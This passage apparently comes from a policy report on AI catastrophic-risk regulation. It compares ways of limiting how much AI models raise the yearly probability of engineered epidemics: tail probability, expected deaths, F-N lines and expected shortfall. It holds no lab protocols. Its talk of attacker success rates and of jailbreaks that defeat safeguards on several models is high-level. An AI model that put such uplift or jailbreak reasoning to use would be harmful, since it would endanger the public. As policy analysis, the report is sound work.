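| Yearly probability of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Yearly probability of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

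The reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, so their agreement with him is weaker support than independent estimates would be. They also disagreed with each other, and for some inputs one reviewer's 90% interval did not overlap with another's.

Righetti estimates that 10 points of uplift (the rise in the share of graduates who can make the virus) come with 0.90 percentage points of added probability. If we simplify by treating the relationship as a straight line, each point of uplift adds 0.09 percentage points. The graduates' new skill accounts for only part of this rise. Righetti also assumes that AI would double the share of biologists who could make the virus, multiply the share of other people who could by ten, and double the rate at which graduates and others try, because success would look more likely. If only the graduates' laboratory skill changes, multiplying Righetti's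 central values gives a rise of about 0.3 percentage points, or 0.03 per point of uplift.

Parry and colleagues collected forecasts for a more successful repeat of the laboratory trial, and these give a slope of about 0.02. The slope stays close to that even if half of the novices succeed, in which case the median forecast of a large outbreak reaches 1.3% a year. This slope is not strictly comparable with Righetti's, because the trial used easier tasks than making influenza and the survey counted only larger outbreaks. The gap between the two slopes is smaller than the uncertainty in Righetti's estimate, where the interval for the added probability runs from about 0.1 to 10 percentage points.

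The third ability in the model is helping to discover new viruses. Righetti estimates that if AI could also do this, the yearly probability of an epidemic would rise only slightly, from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths would rise from 14,000 to 52,000 because the epidemics would be deadlier. This ability would therefore matter little under a limit on the probability of an epidemic, but would be the most dangerous of the three under a limit on expected deaths.

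### Medians and means

Righetti's headline figures are not quite consistent. Dividing 2,000 expected deaths by a probability of 0.15%, or 14,000 by 1.05%, gives about 1.3 million deaths per epidemic, but the model's average is 2.5 million.

The gap is probably there because the 2.5 million is a mean, while Righetti's headline results are medians from 100,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. A log-normal distribution with Righetti's 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths has a median of 1 million but a mean of about 2.7 million, because a few very large epidemics raise the mean. Using the median of 1 million deaths would give 1,500 and 10,500 expected deaths a year, so the difference between mean and median explains most of the gap but perhaps not all of it.

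A limit on expected deaths should use the mean rather than the median. If the simulated results also follow a log-normal distribution, their intervals imply means about four times the medians, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year without the AI system and 58,000 with it. The AI system would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year, instead of the 12,000 in Righetti's summary.

The largest epidemics have a similar effect on the averages in the sources that Righetti compared. Most of these averages were between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but only between 0.4 million and 1.1 million when epidemics that kill more than 100 million people were excluded. One study of influenza pandemics had a much higher average, about 20 million. Forecasters, and especially the subject experts, thought that human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were much less likely than the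 historical record suggests. Righetti thinks this may mean that a virus capable of killing that many people is far harder to design on purpose.

### Four limits from one distribution

The following derivation is an original illustration, and neither Righetti nor any regulator has proposed its limits. It uses the power law from the previous section, with a tail exponent a of 0.6, a cap of 100 million deaths and the minimum of 10,000 deaths from Righetti's definition. With these values, the average epidemic kills 980,000 people, which is within the range of Righetti's sources.

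For a fair comparison, all four limits start from the same judgement, that an epidemic with 100,000 deaths is barely tolerable at a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year. The limit on tail probability is that judgement. Both F-N lines pass through the same point, one with a slope of k = 1 and the other with k = 2. The limit on expected deaths is 100,000 × 1/1,000 = 100 a year.

Let p be the added yearly probability of an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. Each measure gives a different maximum for p:

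- **Tail probability.** About a quarter of the epidemics in the model reach 100,000 deaths. A quarter of p may be at most 1 in 1,000, so p may be at most 0.40%.
- **Expected deaths.** Each epidemic kills 0.98 million people on average, so p may be at most 100/980,000, or 0.010%.
- **F-N line with k = 1.** The curve comes closest to the line at the cap, where the line allows 1 in a million per year. About 1 in 250 epidemics reach the cap, so p may be at most 250 in a million, or 0.025%.
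- **F-N line with k = 2.** At the cap this line allows only 1 in a billion, so p may be at most 250 in a billion, or 0.000025%.

Dividing each maximum by 0.09 gives the permitted uplift. The last column expresses the uplift as a number of people, using the 20 million science graduates in Righetti's model.

| Measure | Permitted added probability per year | Expected deaths per year at that limit | Permitted uplift, in percentage points | Additional graduates able to make the virus |
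|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail probability | 0.40% | 3,900 | 4.4 | 880,000 |
| F-N line, k = 1 | 0.025% | 250 | 0.28 | 56,000 |
| Expected deaths | 0.010% | 100 | 0.11 | 23,000 |
| F-N line, k = 2 | 0.000025% | 0.25 | 0.0003 | 56 |

The loosest limit is about 16,000 times the strictest, although all four measures treat an epidemic with 100,000 deaths the same way. Under one measure, a society could tolerate 880,000 of the graduates in the last column, because almost none of them would ever try to harm anyone. Under the steep line, it could tolerate only about 55.

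Righetti's full scenario adds 0.90 percentage points of probability and the reviewers' version adds 0.5, so both exceed all four limits. A weaker AI model, with one point of uplift, would add 0.09 percentage points, which is within the limit on tail probability but over the other three. Using the slope of 0.02 from Parry and colleagues' survey instead of 0.09 would make every permitted uplift 4.5 times larger, but the steep F-N line would still allow only about a thousandth of a point.

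The cap of 100 million deaths is lenient. Raising it to 8 billion would not change the limit on tail probability. It would make the k = 1 line and the limit on expected deaths about six times stricter, and the k = 2 line about 460 times stricter. The loosest limit would then be about 7 million times the strictest.

### Could a trial detect the permitted uplift?

A capability threshold is useful only if someone can test whether a model has crossed it. In Righetti's baseline, 1% of graduates succeed without help. From that baseline, a randomised trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of 4.4 percentage points at the 5% significance level. Detecting 0.28 points would take about 23,000 people in each group, and detecting 0.11 points would take about 130,000. Detecting the uplift allowed by the k = 2 line would take about 20 billion people in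 each group, which is more than twice the world's population.

The largest public trial so far, which Parry and colleagues' respondents tried to predict, had only 153 participants. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio of the success rate with LLMs to the rate without them. Applied to the internet group's 6.6% success rate, this interval runs from a loss of about 5 percentage points to an uplift of about 11. The trial therefore can't rule out Righetti's 10-point scenario or show that mid-2025 models met any of the four limits.

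The trial did find signs of a smaller effect. Novices with LLMs did better than those without at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Even if that ratio is right, the uplift in percentage points depends on the baseline success rate. With a baseline of 1%, the uplift would be 0.4 points, which exceeds every limit in the table except the one on tail probability.

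These results are also out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 do better. If wrong advice held the novices back, a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier, and better models could help novices with the same skills get further.

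Tests on a computer are cheaper and can include far more people, but they measure performance on digital tasks rather than physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a study in which novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of digital tasks. A developer can't simply put that ratio into Righetti's model because, as Anterola and colleagues explain, an attacker must complete a chain of stages. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each stage, so if a physical stage remains very hard, the product stays small even after large gains at the informational stages. They add that the physical barriers are weakening, and that an attacker who can choose between several routes past a barrier has a better chance than any single route would give.

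One proposal for a future biology threshold would have experts estimate AI's effect at the hardest stages, then combine their answers in a simulation, although nobody has the data to apply it yet. Stronger safeguards would begin if the simulation's 90th-percentile result were more than, for example, a doubling of the attacker's probability of success. In Righetti's model, a doubling with no change in the number of attempts would add 0.15 percentage points to the yearly probability of an epidemic. That is within the limit on tail probability, but it is 6 times the limit from the k = 1 line and 15 times the limit from expected deaths, so a trigger set at a doubling could be too lenient under those two limits.

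A developer bound by one of the stricter measures would therefore have to rely on a threshold well below the smallest uplift a trial could detect, or show that its safeguards keep nearly all attackers from using the model. Under the steep line, neither would be enough, because no test could show that a safeguard fails as rarely as that line requires.

### With a thinner tail

The four measures give much more similar capability limits if very large epidemics are rarer. With a tail exponent of 1.5 instead of 0.6, only about 1 in a million epidemics reach 100 million deaths, and the average epidemic kills about 30,000 people. The shared point stays at 100,000 deaths and 1 in 1,000 per year.

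| Measure | Permitted added probability, a = 0.6 | Permitted added probability, a = 1.5 | Permitted uplift, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail probability | 0.40% | 3.2% | 35 points |
| F-N line, k = 1 | 0.025% | 1.0% | 11 points |
| Expected deaths | 0.010% | 0.34% | 3.7 points |
| F-N line, k = 2 | 0.000025% | 0.10% | 1.1 points |

The spread falls from 16,000 to about 30. Righetti's scenario would now pass the limit on tail probability and, narrowly, the k = 1 line, but would still fail the other two. (An uplift of 35 points is far beyond the 10 that Righetti modelled, so the straight-line conversion is least reliable there.)

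The k = 2 line changes most, by a factor of 4,000, because it depends almost entirely on how many epidemics reach the cap. The limit on tail probability also loosens, by a factor of eight, even though it ignores deaths beyond 100,000, because fewer of the epidemics that reach 10,000 deaths go on to reach 100,000.

An analyst who wanted the looser limits would have to defend the thinner tail, which has an exponent of 1.5. Its average of 30,000 deaths is less than a tenth of the lowest average Righetti found after leaving out events with more than 100 million deaths. But the exponent is within the statistical range of Cirillo and Taleb's estimate, so the historical data alone can't settle which exponent is right. The analyst might also argue that deliberate epidemics would mostly be small, and the experts in Righetti's survey leaned toward that view. Choosing between exponents of 0.6 and 1.5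 changes the capability limit under the steep line more than all the disagreement over how much laboratory uplift matters.

### Moving the shared point

The ranking in the first table also depends on where the limits meet. Suppose the government starts from the largest epidemic instead, and decides that 100 million deaths are just tolerable at 1 in a million per year. This still allows 100 expected deaths a year, and the k = 1 line does not move, because the old and new points both lie on it. The other two limits change. The table below uses an exponent of 0.6 again and moves the shared point along the k = 1 line.

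| Shared point | Tail probability | F-N line, k = 1 | Expected deaths | F-N line, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths, 1 in 1,000 a year | 0.40% | 0.025% | 0.010% | 0.000025% |
| 1 million deaths, 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.025% | 0.010% | 0.00025% |
| 10 million deaths, 1 in 100,000 | 0.063% | 0.025% | 0.010% | 0.0025% |
| 100 million deaths, 1 in a million | 0.025% | 0.025% | 0.010% | 0.025% |

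In the bottom row, the limit on tail probability and both F-N lines permit the same AI model, with 0.28 points of uplift. With a tail this fat, each line is tightest at 100 million deaths, where all three limits now allow the same frequency. The limit on expected deaths is slightly stricter because it adds up the harm from events of every size, while the other three depend only on the frequency at 100 million deaths. The steep line was strict in the top row because it was set from a judgement about 100,000 deaths and extended to an event a thousand times larger, not because a slope of 2 is strict by itself.

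A supporter of the steep slope might therefore want to fix the line at the top, where it agrees with the others. But a steep line that passes through 1 in a million at 100 million deaths is very loose at lower death tolls. It allows an epidemic with 100,000 deaths every year, and one with a million deaths every hundred years. If the tail is as fat as assumed, this looseness does not matter, because an AI model that stays under the line at the top has to be far below it everywhere else. If the exponent is 1.5 instead, neither the steep line nor the limit on tail probability would rule out an AI model that was certain to cause an epidemic every year. Expected deaths from that model would be about 30,000 a year, and the limits on expected deaths and the k = 1 line would still forbid it.

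Choosing the point partly means choosing whose judgement to trust. Governments have experienced epidemics with 100,000 deaths, and forecasters have estimated their probability. Few people can say whether 1 in a million per year is tolerable for 100 million deaths, or whether 1 in 10 million would be better. With either the steep line or the k = 1 line, that disagreement would change the permitted probability tenfold. A regulator could reduce the problem by setting separate limits for two death tolls, which would determine the slope between them. This would require more decisions, but nobody would have to choose a slope in the abstract.

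### Industrial limits at pandemic size

The British and Dutch lines for industrial sites already have heights and slopes, so a regulator might be tempted to extend them. With the exponent of 0.6 and the cap of 100 million deaths, both are tightest at the cap:

British line, 0.01/N: 10^-10 ÷ 0.004 = 2.5×10^-8 per year

Dutch line, 10^-3/N^2: 10^-19 ÷ 0.004 = 2.5×10^-17 per year

The 0.004 is the share of epidemics that reach the cap (1 in 250). In Righetti's model, the British line would permit AI to help about six more graduates out of 20 million make the virus. The Dutch line works out to less than a hundred-millionth of a person, so it would permit none.

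These limits are stricter than anything the rules require of industry. An AI model exactly at the extended British limit would cause about 0.025 expected deaths a year among everyone on Earth. HSE's inspectors allowed a single chemical site 0.075 a year, three times as many, before they treated its risk as uncomfortably high. A model at the extended Dutch limit would cause one death every 40 billion years on average, about three times the age of the universe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's reasoning implies that no safety argument could support a figure of 10^-17.

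The industrial lines give these results because regulators wrote them for single plants. Ziosi and colleagues note that British nuclear limits are also stated per plant-year, meaning one plant operating for one year. A country tolerates far more risk from all its plants together. If each of the roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites in Britain were exactly at the limit for accidents with 1,000 deaths, the country would have one such accident about every 70 years on average. An AI model that anyone in the world can use is more like a whole industry than a single plant.

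Regulators also had no reason to think about the far end of the line, and HSE's own calculations stopped at 1,000 deaths. Extending the line to 100 million deaths applies it to an event 100,000 times larger. Over that range, the slope almost entirely determines the permitted frequency, but the British and Dutch regulators chose their slopes with accidents of tens or hundreds of deaths in mind.

Scaling the line up with the population doesn't solve the problem. If a typical plant endangers 10,000 people, the world's population equals that around 800,000 plants, so a regulator might raise the British line by that factor, to 8,000/N. The permitted probability of an epidemic then becomes 2% a year, which is five times the loosest limit in the illustration and more than twice what Righetti's scenario adds. This seems too lenient, and the reasoning behind it is weak, because people who accept many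 local accidents from 800,000 separate plants haven't thereby accepted a single event that kills 100 million people, which those plants could never cause. The result depends on whether the regulator treats the world as one site or as 800,000, and the industrial rules contain no guidance on which is right.

A limit on a plant covers all the risk the plant creates, and closing the plant removes that risk. AI, however, adds to a danger that exists without it. Righetti's baseline for that danger, 0.15% a year without AI, is already about 60,000 times the extended British limit.

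## Whether the rules stay consistent across many models

British and Dutch regulators wrote their limits for one plant at a time. An AI regulator would have to apply a limit to many models from several developers, relying mostly on the developers' own estimates. Some measures give contradictory results when used this way, and some are much easier than others to satisfy without reducing the risk.

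### Evans and Verlander's objections

Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that F-N lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. To apply a line, a regulator divides the height of the F-N curve by the height of the line at each number of deaths. The result depends only on the largest of these ratios, and the system passes if that ratio is 1 or less.

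As an earlier example showed, a site can pass with 0.075 expected deaths a year if its curve follows the British line, 0.01/N, exactly up to 1,000 deaths, while a site with fewer expected deaths can fail. This is hard to defend even for someone who cares mainly about large accidents. For example, a site fails if its only possible accident would kill 1,000 people and has a frequency of 1.1×10^-5 a year, just over the 10^-5 that the line allows. Its expected deaths are only 0.011 a year. The site that passes has 1,000-death accidents almost as often, and it has smaller accidents too.

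Evans and Verlander thought the inconsistency was more serious. If two systems are each exactly at their limit, the pair should be exactly at the sum of the two limits. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example where this fails. Two systems each have the limit 1/N. One has an accident every ten years that kills 10 people, and the other has an accident every hundred years that kills 100, so both are exactly at their limits. The limit for the pair is 2/N, which allows 0.2 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths and 0.02 with 100 or more. The pair's actual frequencies are 0.11 and 0.01. The highest ratio of actual to allowed frequency is therefore 0.55, so the pair seems to have almost half its allowance left.

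An owner of both systems could use up that allowance. If both accidents became 80% more frequent, each system would fail if assessed alone, but the two would still pass if assessed together. An AI developer could do the same by submitting one assessment for two models, one that helps with attacks on power grids and one that helps with pathogens.

The inconsistency disappears if the two curves have the same shape, because the largest ratio then occurs at the same number of deaths. If AI models change only how often epidemics start, not how deadly they are, an F-N line treats the models consistently. The inconsistency returns if one model also makes epidemics deadlier, or if the regulator counts cyberattacks on the same curve.

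Evans and Verlander recommended minimising expected disutility instead. The regulator gives each possible accident a score for how bad it would be, multiplies the score by the accident's frequency, and adds up the results. If the score is the number of deaths, the total is expected deaths. A regulator who considers large accidents disproportionately bad can give them higher scores, as HSE did when it raised the number of deaths to the power of 1.4. With either kind of score, the total for a group of systems is exactly the sum of their separate totals. In the example above, each system causes one expected death a year and the pair causes two. If both accidents became 80% more frequent, the pair would cause 3.6 and fail.

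This method also requires the regulator to write down the scores, some of which are extreme. In *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj converts them to money at 7 million Swiss francs per death. A slope of 2 then implies that an accident with 1,000 deaths does almost 7 trillion francs of harm on top of the deaths themselves. World output is less than 100 trillion francs a year. Høj recommends estimating the indirect harm of large accidents directly.

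In *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, Jonkman and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to derive F-N lines from expected utility theory. They defend the lines as practical tools that worked in Dutch industrial policy. Authorities there had to justify their decisions whether a risk fell above or below the line, so the line prompted scrutiny without settling the decision.

That defence works well for a chemical site, where officials can look at the whole curve and ask the operator about it. It is weaker for backward derivation, which reduces the line to a single capability threshold, because the staff who later test a model against that threshold see only a score. The defence would work for AI only if crossing the threshold led to a review of the full risk estimate.

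### Ten developers, each within the limit

Under any of the measures, a limit on each model still lets the total risk grow with the number of models. Suppose a government allows each model to add at most a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an epidemic with 100,000 or more deaths, and ten developers each release a model that adds 9 in 10,000. All ten comply, but if their contributions are independent, the chance of at least one such epidemic is about 0.9% a year, or 8.6% over a decade. Likewise, under a limit of 100 expected deaths per model, ten models with 90 each would comply but add 900 in total.

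The Dutch flood engineers avoided this by starting from a national total. They reasoned that local developments that each seemed acceptable could together create a risk that the country would not accept. Their rule effectively limits the variance of the national death toll. Variances of independent sites add up, so if there are 1,000 sites, each may have a thousandth of the national variance. With the national limit the engineers chose, this gives the line 10^-3/N^2, which Dutch policy already used for industrial sites. If the number of sites doubled, the limit for each would have to halve.

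A regulator could derive limits for AI models in the same way, but would need to know how many models there will be. Developers release new ones every few months, so a limit calculated for ten models could soon be too loose. The regulator could instead fix the total risk and require developers to obtain a share of it for each new model, perhaps the share of an older model that is being withdrawn. Equal shares would be simplest, but Jongejan's argument against uniform limits applies to them too. If one developer can reduce risk more cheaply than another, giving it the smaller share achieves the same total at a lower cost to society.

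Expected deaths are the easiest measure to divide. A total of 100 a year can be split into 10 for each of ten models, whether or not the models tend to cause harm at the same time. The Dutch formula works only if the sites are independent. If one jailbreak worked on all ten models, so that they always failed together, their standard deviations would add instead of their variances. C for each model would then have to be a hundredth of the national value, rather than the tenth that would be enough if the models were independent.

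Smaller shares also make the capability limit harder to test. In the earlier illustration, the limit on tail probability permitted an uplift of 4.4 percentage points, which a trial with about 250 people in each group could detect. A one-tenth share would permit only 0.44 points, and detecting that would take about 10,000 people in each group.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks have a similar problem with value at risk, the loss that an investment has at most a stated chance of exceeding. Suppose a bond has a 0.9% chance of losing £1 million and otherwise loses nothing. Its value at risk at the 1% level is zero, because the chance of any loss is below 1%. Two such bonds with independent risks have a 1.8% chance of at least one loss, so their combined value at risk is £1 million. A bank that required a value at risk of zero could hold either bond but not both.

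A limit on tail probability, the probability that losses exceed a given size, is equivalent to a limit on value at risk, the loss exceeded with a given probability. Two AI models can therefore each be acceptable under such a limit but unacceptable together.

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes (or another chosen share). For one bond, nine tenths of the worst 1% are losses of £1 million, so the expected shortfall is £900,000. For the two bonds together it is just over £1 million, less than the £1.8 million sum of their separate figures. The expected shortfall of a combination can never exceed the sum of the separate figures. If each trader at a bank stays within a limit on expected shortfall, the whole portfolio will stay within the sum of those limits. The bank still has to choose limits whose sum it can accept, as a regulator would with AI developers.

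For AI, a regulator could limit the average number of deaths in the worst 1 in 1,000 years. This would distinguish between models A and B from the earlier comparison, which each added a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an epidemic, because the average would be 100,001 deaths for A and a billion for B. But it would still underrate the risk from model C, which had a 1 in 2 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 90,000 people. C's average would be 90,000, slightly below A's, although its expected deaths are 450 times as high.

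If a model's only harm comes from events with a total probability below 1 in 1,000 a year, its expected shortfall over the worst 1 in 1,000 years is 1,000 times its expected annual deaths, because those years include every death the model causes. A limit of 100,000 deaths on expected shortfall is therefore the same as a limit of 100 on expected annual deaths, and estimates of both depend equally on the tail exponent and the largest possible epidemic. A regulator who switched from tail probability to expected shortfall would get limits that can be added up, but would have to estimate the worst case.

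### When several models offer the same help

Adding up the risk from separate models assumes that their contributions don't overlap. Suppose ten companies' models all give attackers the same help with the same laboratory steps, and any one of them alone would add 0.09 percentage points to the yearly probability of an epidemic. An attacker needs only one model, so all ten together also add about 0.09 points. Comparing each model with a world without AI and summing the results gives 0.9 points, which is ten times too high. If each model is instead compared with a world that already has the other nine, it adds nothing, and every company could truthfully claim that withdrawing its own model would save nobody.

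*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reviewed twelve companies' policies and found that several already measure risk relative to their competitors. This is one of the shifting baselines that Ziosi and colleagues warn about. If ten successive releases each add 0.05 points to the risk from the best model already available, each meets a limit of 0.1 points per release, but together they add 0.5 points. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe, so the permitted risk does not rise with each generation.

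Models that help with different stages of an attack can add more risk together than the sum of what each adds alone. Righetti's baseline is a 0.15% yearly probability of an epidemic without AI. If one model doubled an attacker's chance of success at planning, it would add 0.15 percentage points, provided the number of attempts stayed the same. A second model that doubled the chance of success in the laboratory would add the same amount on its own. An attacker who used both would be four times as likely to succeed, so together they would add 0.45 points. That exceeds the 0.40 points permitted by the limit on tail probability in the earlier illustration, even though each model would pass on its own.

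A regulator therefore needs an estimate of the risk from all available models together, compared with a world without AI. No company can produce this estimate alone, because each knows little about its competitors' unreleased models and safeguards. The estimate also depends heavily on the least protected model. If nine companies block a dangerous request and the tenth answers it, attackers will use the tenth. Requiring the same safeguards for every model above a given capability would be simpler than working out each company's share of the risk.

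### Which estimates can outsiders check?

Nobody can check compliance by counting deaths, because even at the loosest limit in the earlier illustration, an AI model would cause an epidemic only about once in 250 years on average. Outsiders can check parts of the estimate, for example by repeating capability tests, trying to break the safeguards, or scoring the forecasters on questions that will be answered sooner. They have no comparable way to test the tail exponent or the size of the largest possible epidemic. A developer that wanted a looser capability limit could change these two assumptions and still cite historical data or expert opinion for them.

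The table shows how much each measure's limit would loosen if one assumption in the earlier illustration changed at a time. That illustration used an exponent of 0.6 and a largest epidemic of 100 million deaths.

| Measure | Raise the tail exponent to 1.5 | Lower the largest epidemic to 10 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Tail probability (100,000 or more deaths) | 8 times looser | No change |
| Expected deaths | 33 times | 2.6 times |
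| F-N line, k = 1 | 40 times | 2.5 times |
| F-N line, k = 2 | 4,000 times | 25 times |

The k = 2 line looks the strictest, but it is also the easiest to satisfy by adjusting assumptions. A limit on tail probability leaves the least room for such adjustments, and outside forecasters can estimate that probability themselves.

A regulator could remove most of developers' room to choose their own assumptions by prescribing both the exponent and the size of the largest epidemic, much as the Dutch government prescribed a single risk model for chemical sites. Developers would then have to estimate only how much a model raises the probability of an epidemic, and all four measures would become limits on that probability. Outsiders could check compliance equally well under each measure. However, if the prescribed tail were too thin, all developers' limits would be too loose. A fixed tail would also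 fail to account for models that make epidemics deadlier, unless the regulator prescribed a separate tail for them.

Developers can still manipulate the probability. The EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin for uncertainty, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out. One way to add a margin is to compare the limit with the top of the estimate's 90% interval instead of its median. In Righetti's main scenario, this would raise the yearly probability of an epidemic from 1.05% to 12.75%. But because a narrower interval has a lower top, it would also reward developers for claiming more certainty than the evidence allows, so someone else would have to review the interval.

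Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, outline a system in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with preset tolerances before certifying an AI model for deployment. They stress that a capability score is an input to a risk model and can't replace its result. They also criticise published estimates for paying too little attention to how the probabilities of different events depend on each other, which matters especially when several AI models share a weakness.

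Company policies currently give auditors little to compare a risk estimate with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reviewed twelve policies and found that none expressed risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. xAI gave a severity for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but no probability. No company described how it had set its tolerance, and none gave a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. An auditor who found that a model added a 1 in 500 yearly chance of a catastrophe could not tell from these policies whether the company had broken its own rules.

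### Combining two limits

A government can use more than one measure. If it limits all AI models together to 100 expected deaths a year, they can add at most 1 in a million to the yearly probability of an epidemic with 100 million or more deaths, because a higher probability would by itself mean more than 100 expected deaths a year. The same reasoning applies to every other death toll, so models that together meet the limit also stay within the k = 1 line, F(N) ≤ 100/N.

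A separate cap on the largest events therefore makes a difference only if it is stricter than 1 in a million. If the government sets it at 1 in 10 million, the permitted probability of an epidemic in the illustration falls from 0.010% to 0.0025%. If the tail exponent is 1.5 instead of 0.6, the largest epidemics are so rare that the cap has no effect, and the limit on expected deaths determines the permitted probability.

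This combination gives extra weight only to the very largest events, whereas a slope of 2 also treats an accident with 50 deaths as disproportionately bad. The government would still have to justify the stricter cap, for example by pointing to the loss of future generations or the collapse of institutions. It could divide both limits among developers fairly easily, because expected deaths add exactly and the probabilities of rare events add approximately.

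The cap would also restrict trade-offs between good and bad effects. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle that allows a new risk if risk elsewhere has fallen by at least as much. Under a limit on expected deaths alone, a company whose model saved 5,000 lives a year through better medical diagnosis could argue that it may add 5,000 expected deaths from pandemics. With the tail used in the illustration, an epidemic with 100 million deaths would then have a yearly probability of about 1 in 50,000, roughly 200 times the cap.

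TU Delft describes a stricter version of the same idea, an F-N line with a vertical cut-off, which forbids any accident above a certain size, however unlikely. A chemical plant can meet this rule if the number of people living within reach of an accident is below the cut-off. No developer could prove that a capable AI model has no chance of contributing to a pandemic, so a cap for AI has to include a probability, or it would forbid every such model.

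But the probability of an epidemic with 100 million deaths is also the hardest to estimate. Nuclear regulators deal with a similar difficulty by requiring some protections regardless of the estimated risk. In Touzet and colleagues' example, a nuclear plant must show that its emergency cooling would prevent damage to the reactor core after a major pipe break, even if the worst single failure of a safety system happened at the same time. The plant passes or fails regardless of how likely the accident is. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) combine such requirements with probability estimates.

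A regulator could forbid the release of any AI model that can help discover new viruses unless its safeguards withstand a fixed set of attacks. In Righetti's estimates, this ability barely changed the probability of an epidemic but nearly quadrupled expected deaths, so a fixed requirement makes sense here. Outsiders could repeat the test without agreeing on a tail exponent. However, passing would show only that the safeguards stopped the attacks the testers tried. Nobody can yet predict a large AI model's behavior from its design, as engineers can predict a cooling system's from its design and the laws of physics, and Touzet and colleagues call for research into AI systems that engineers could prove safe.
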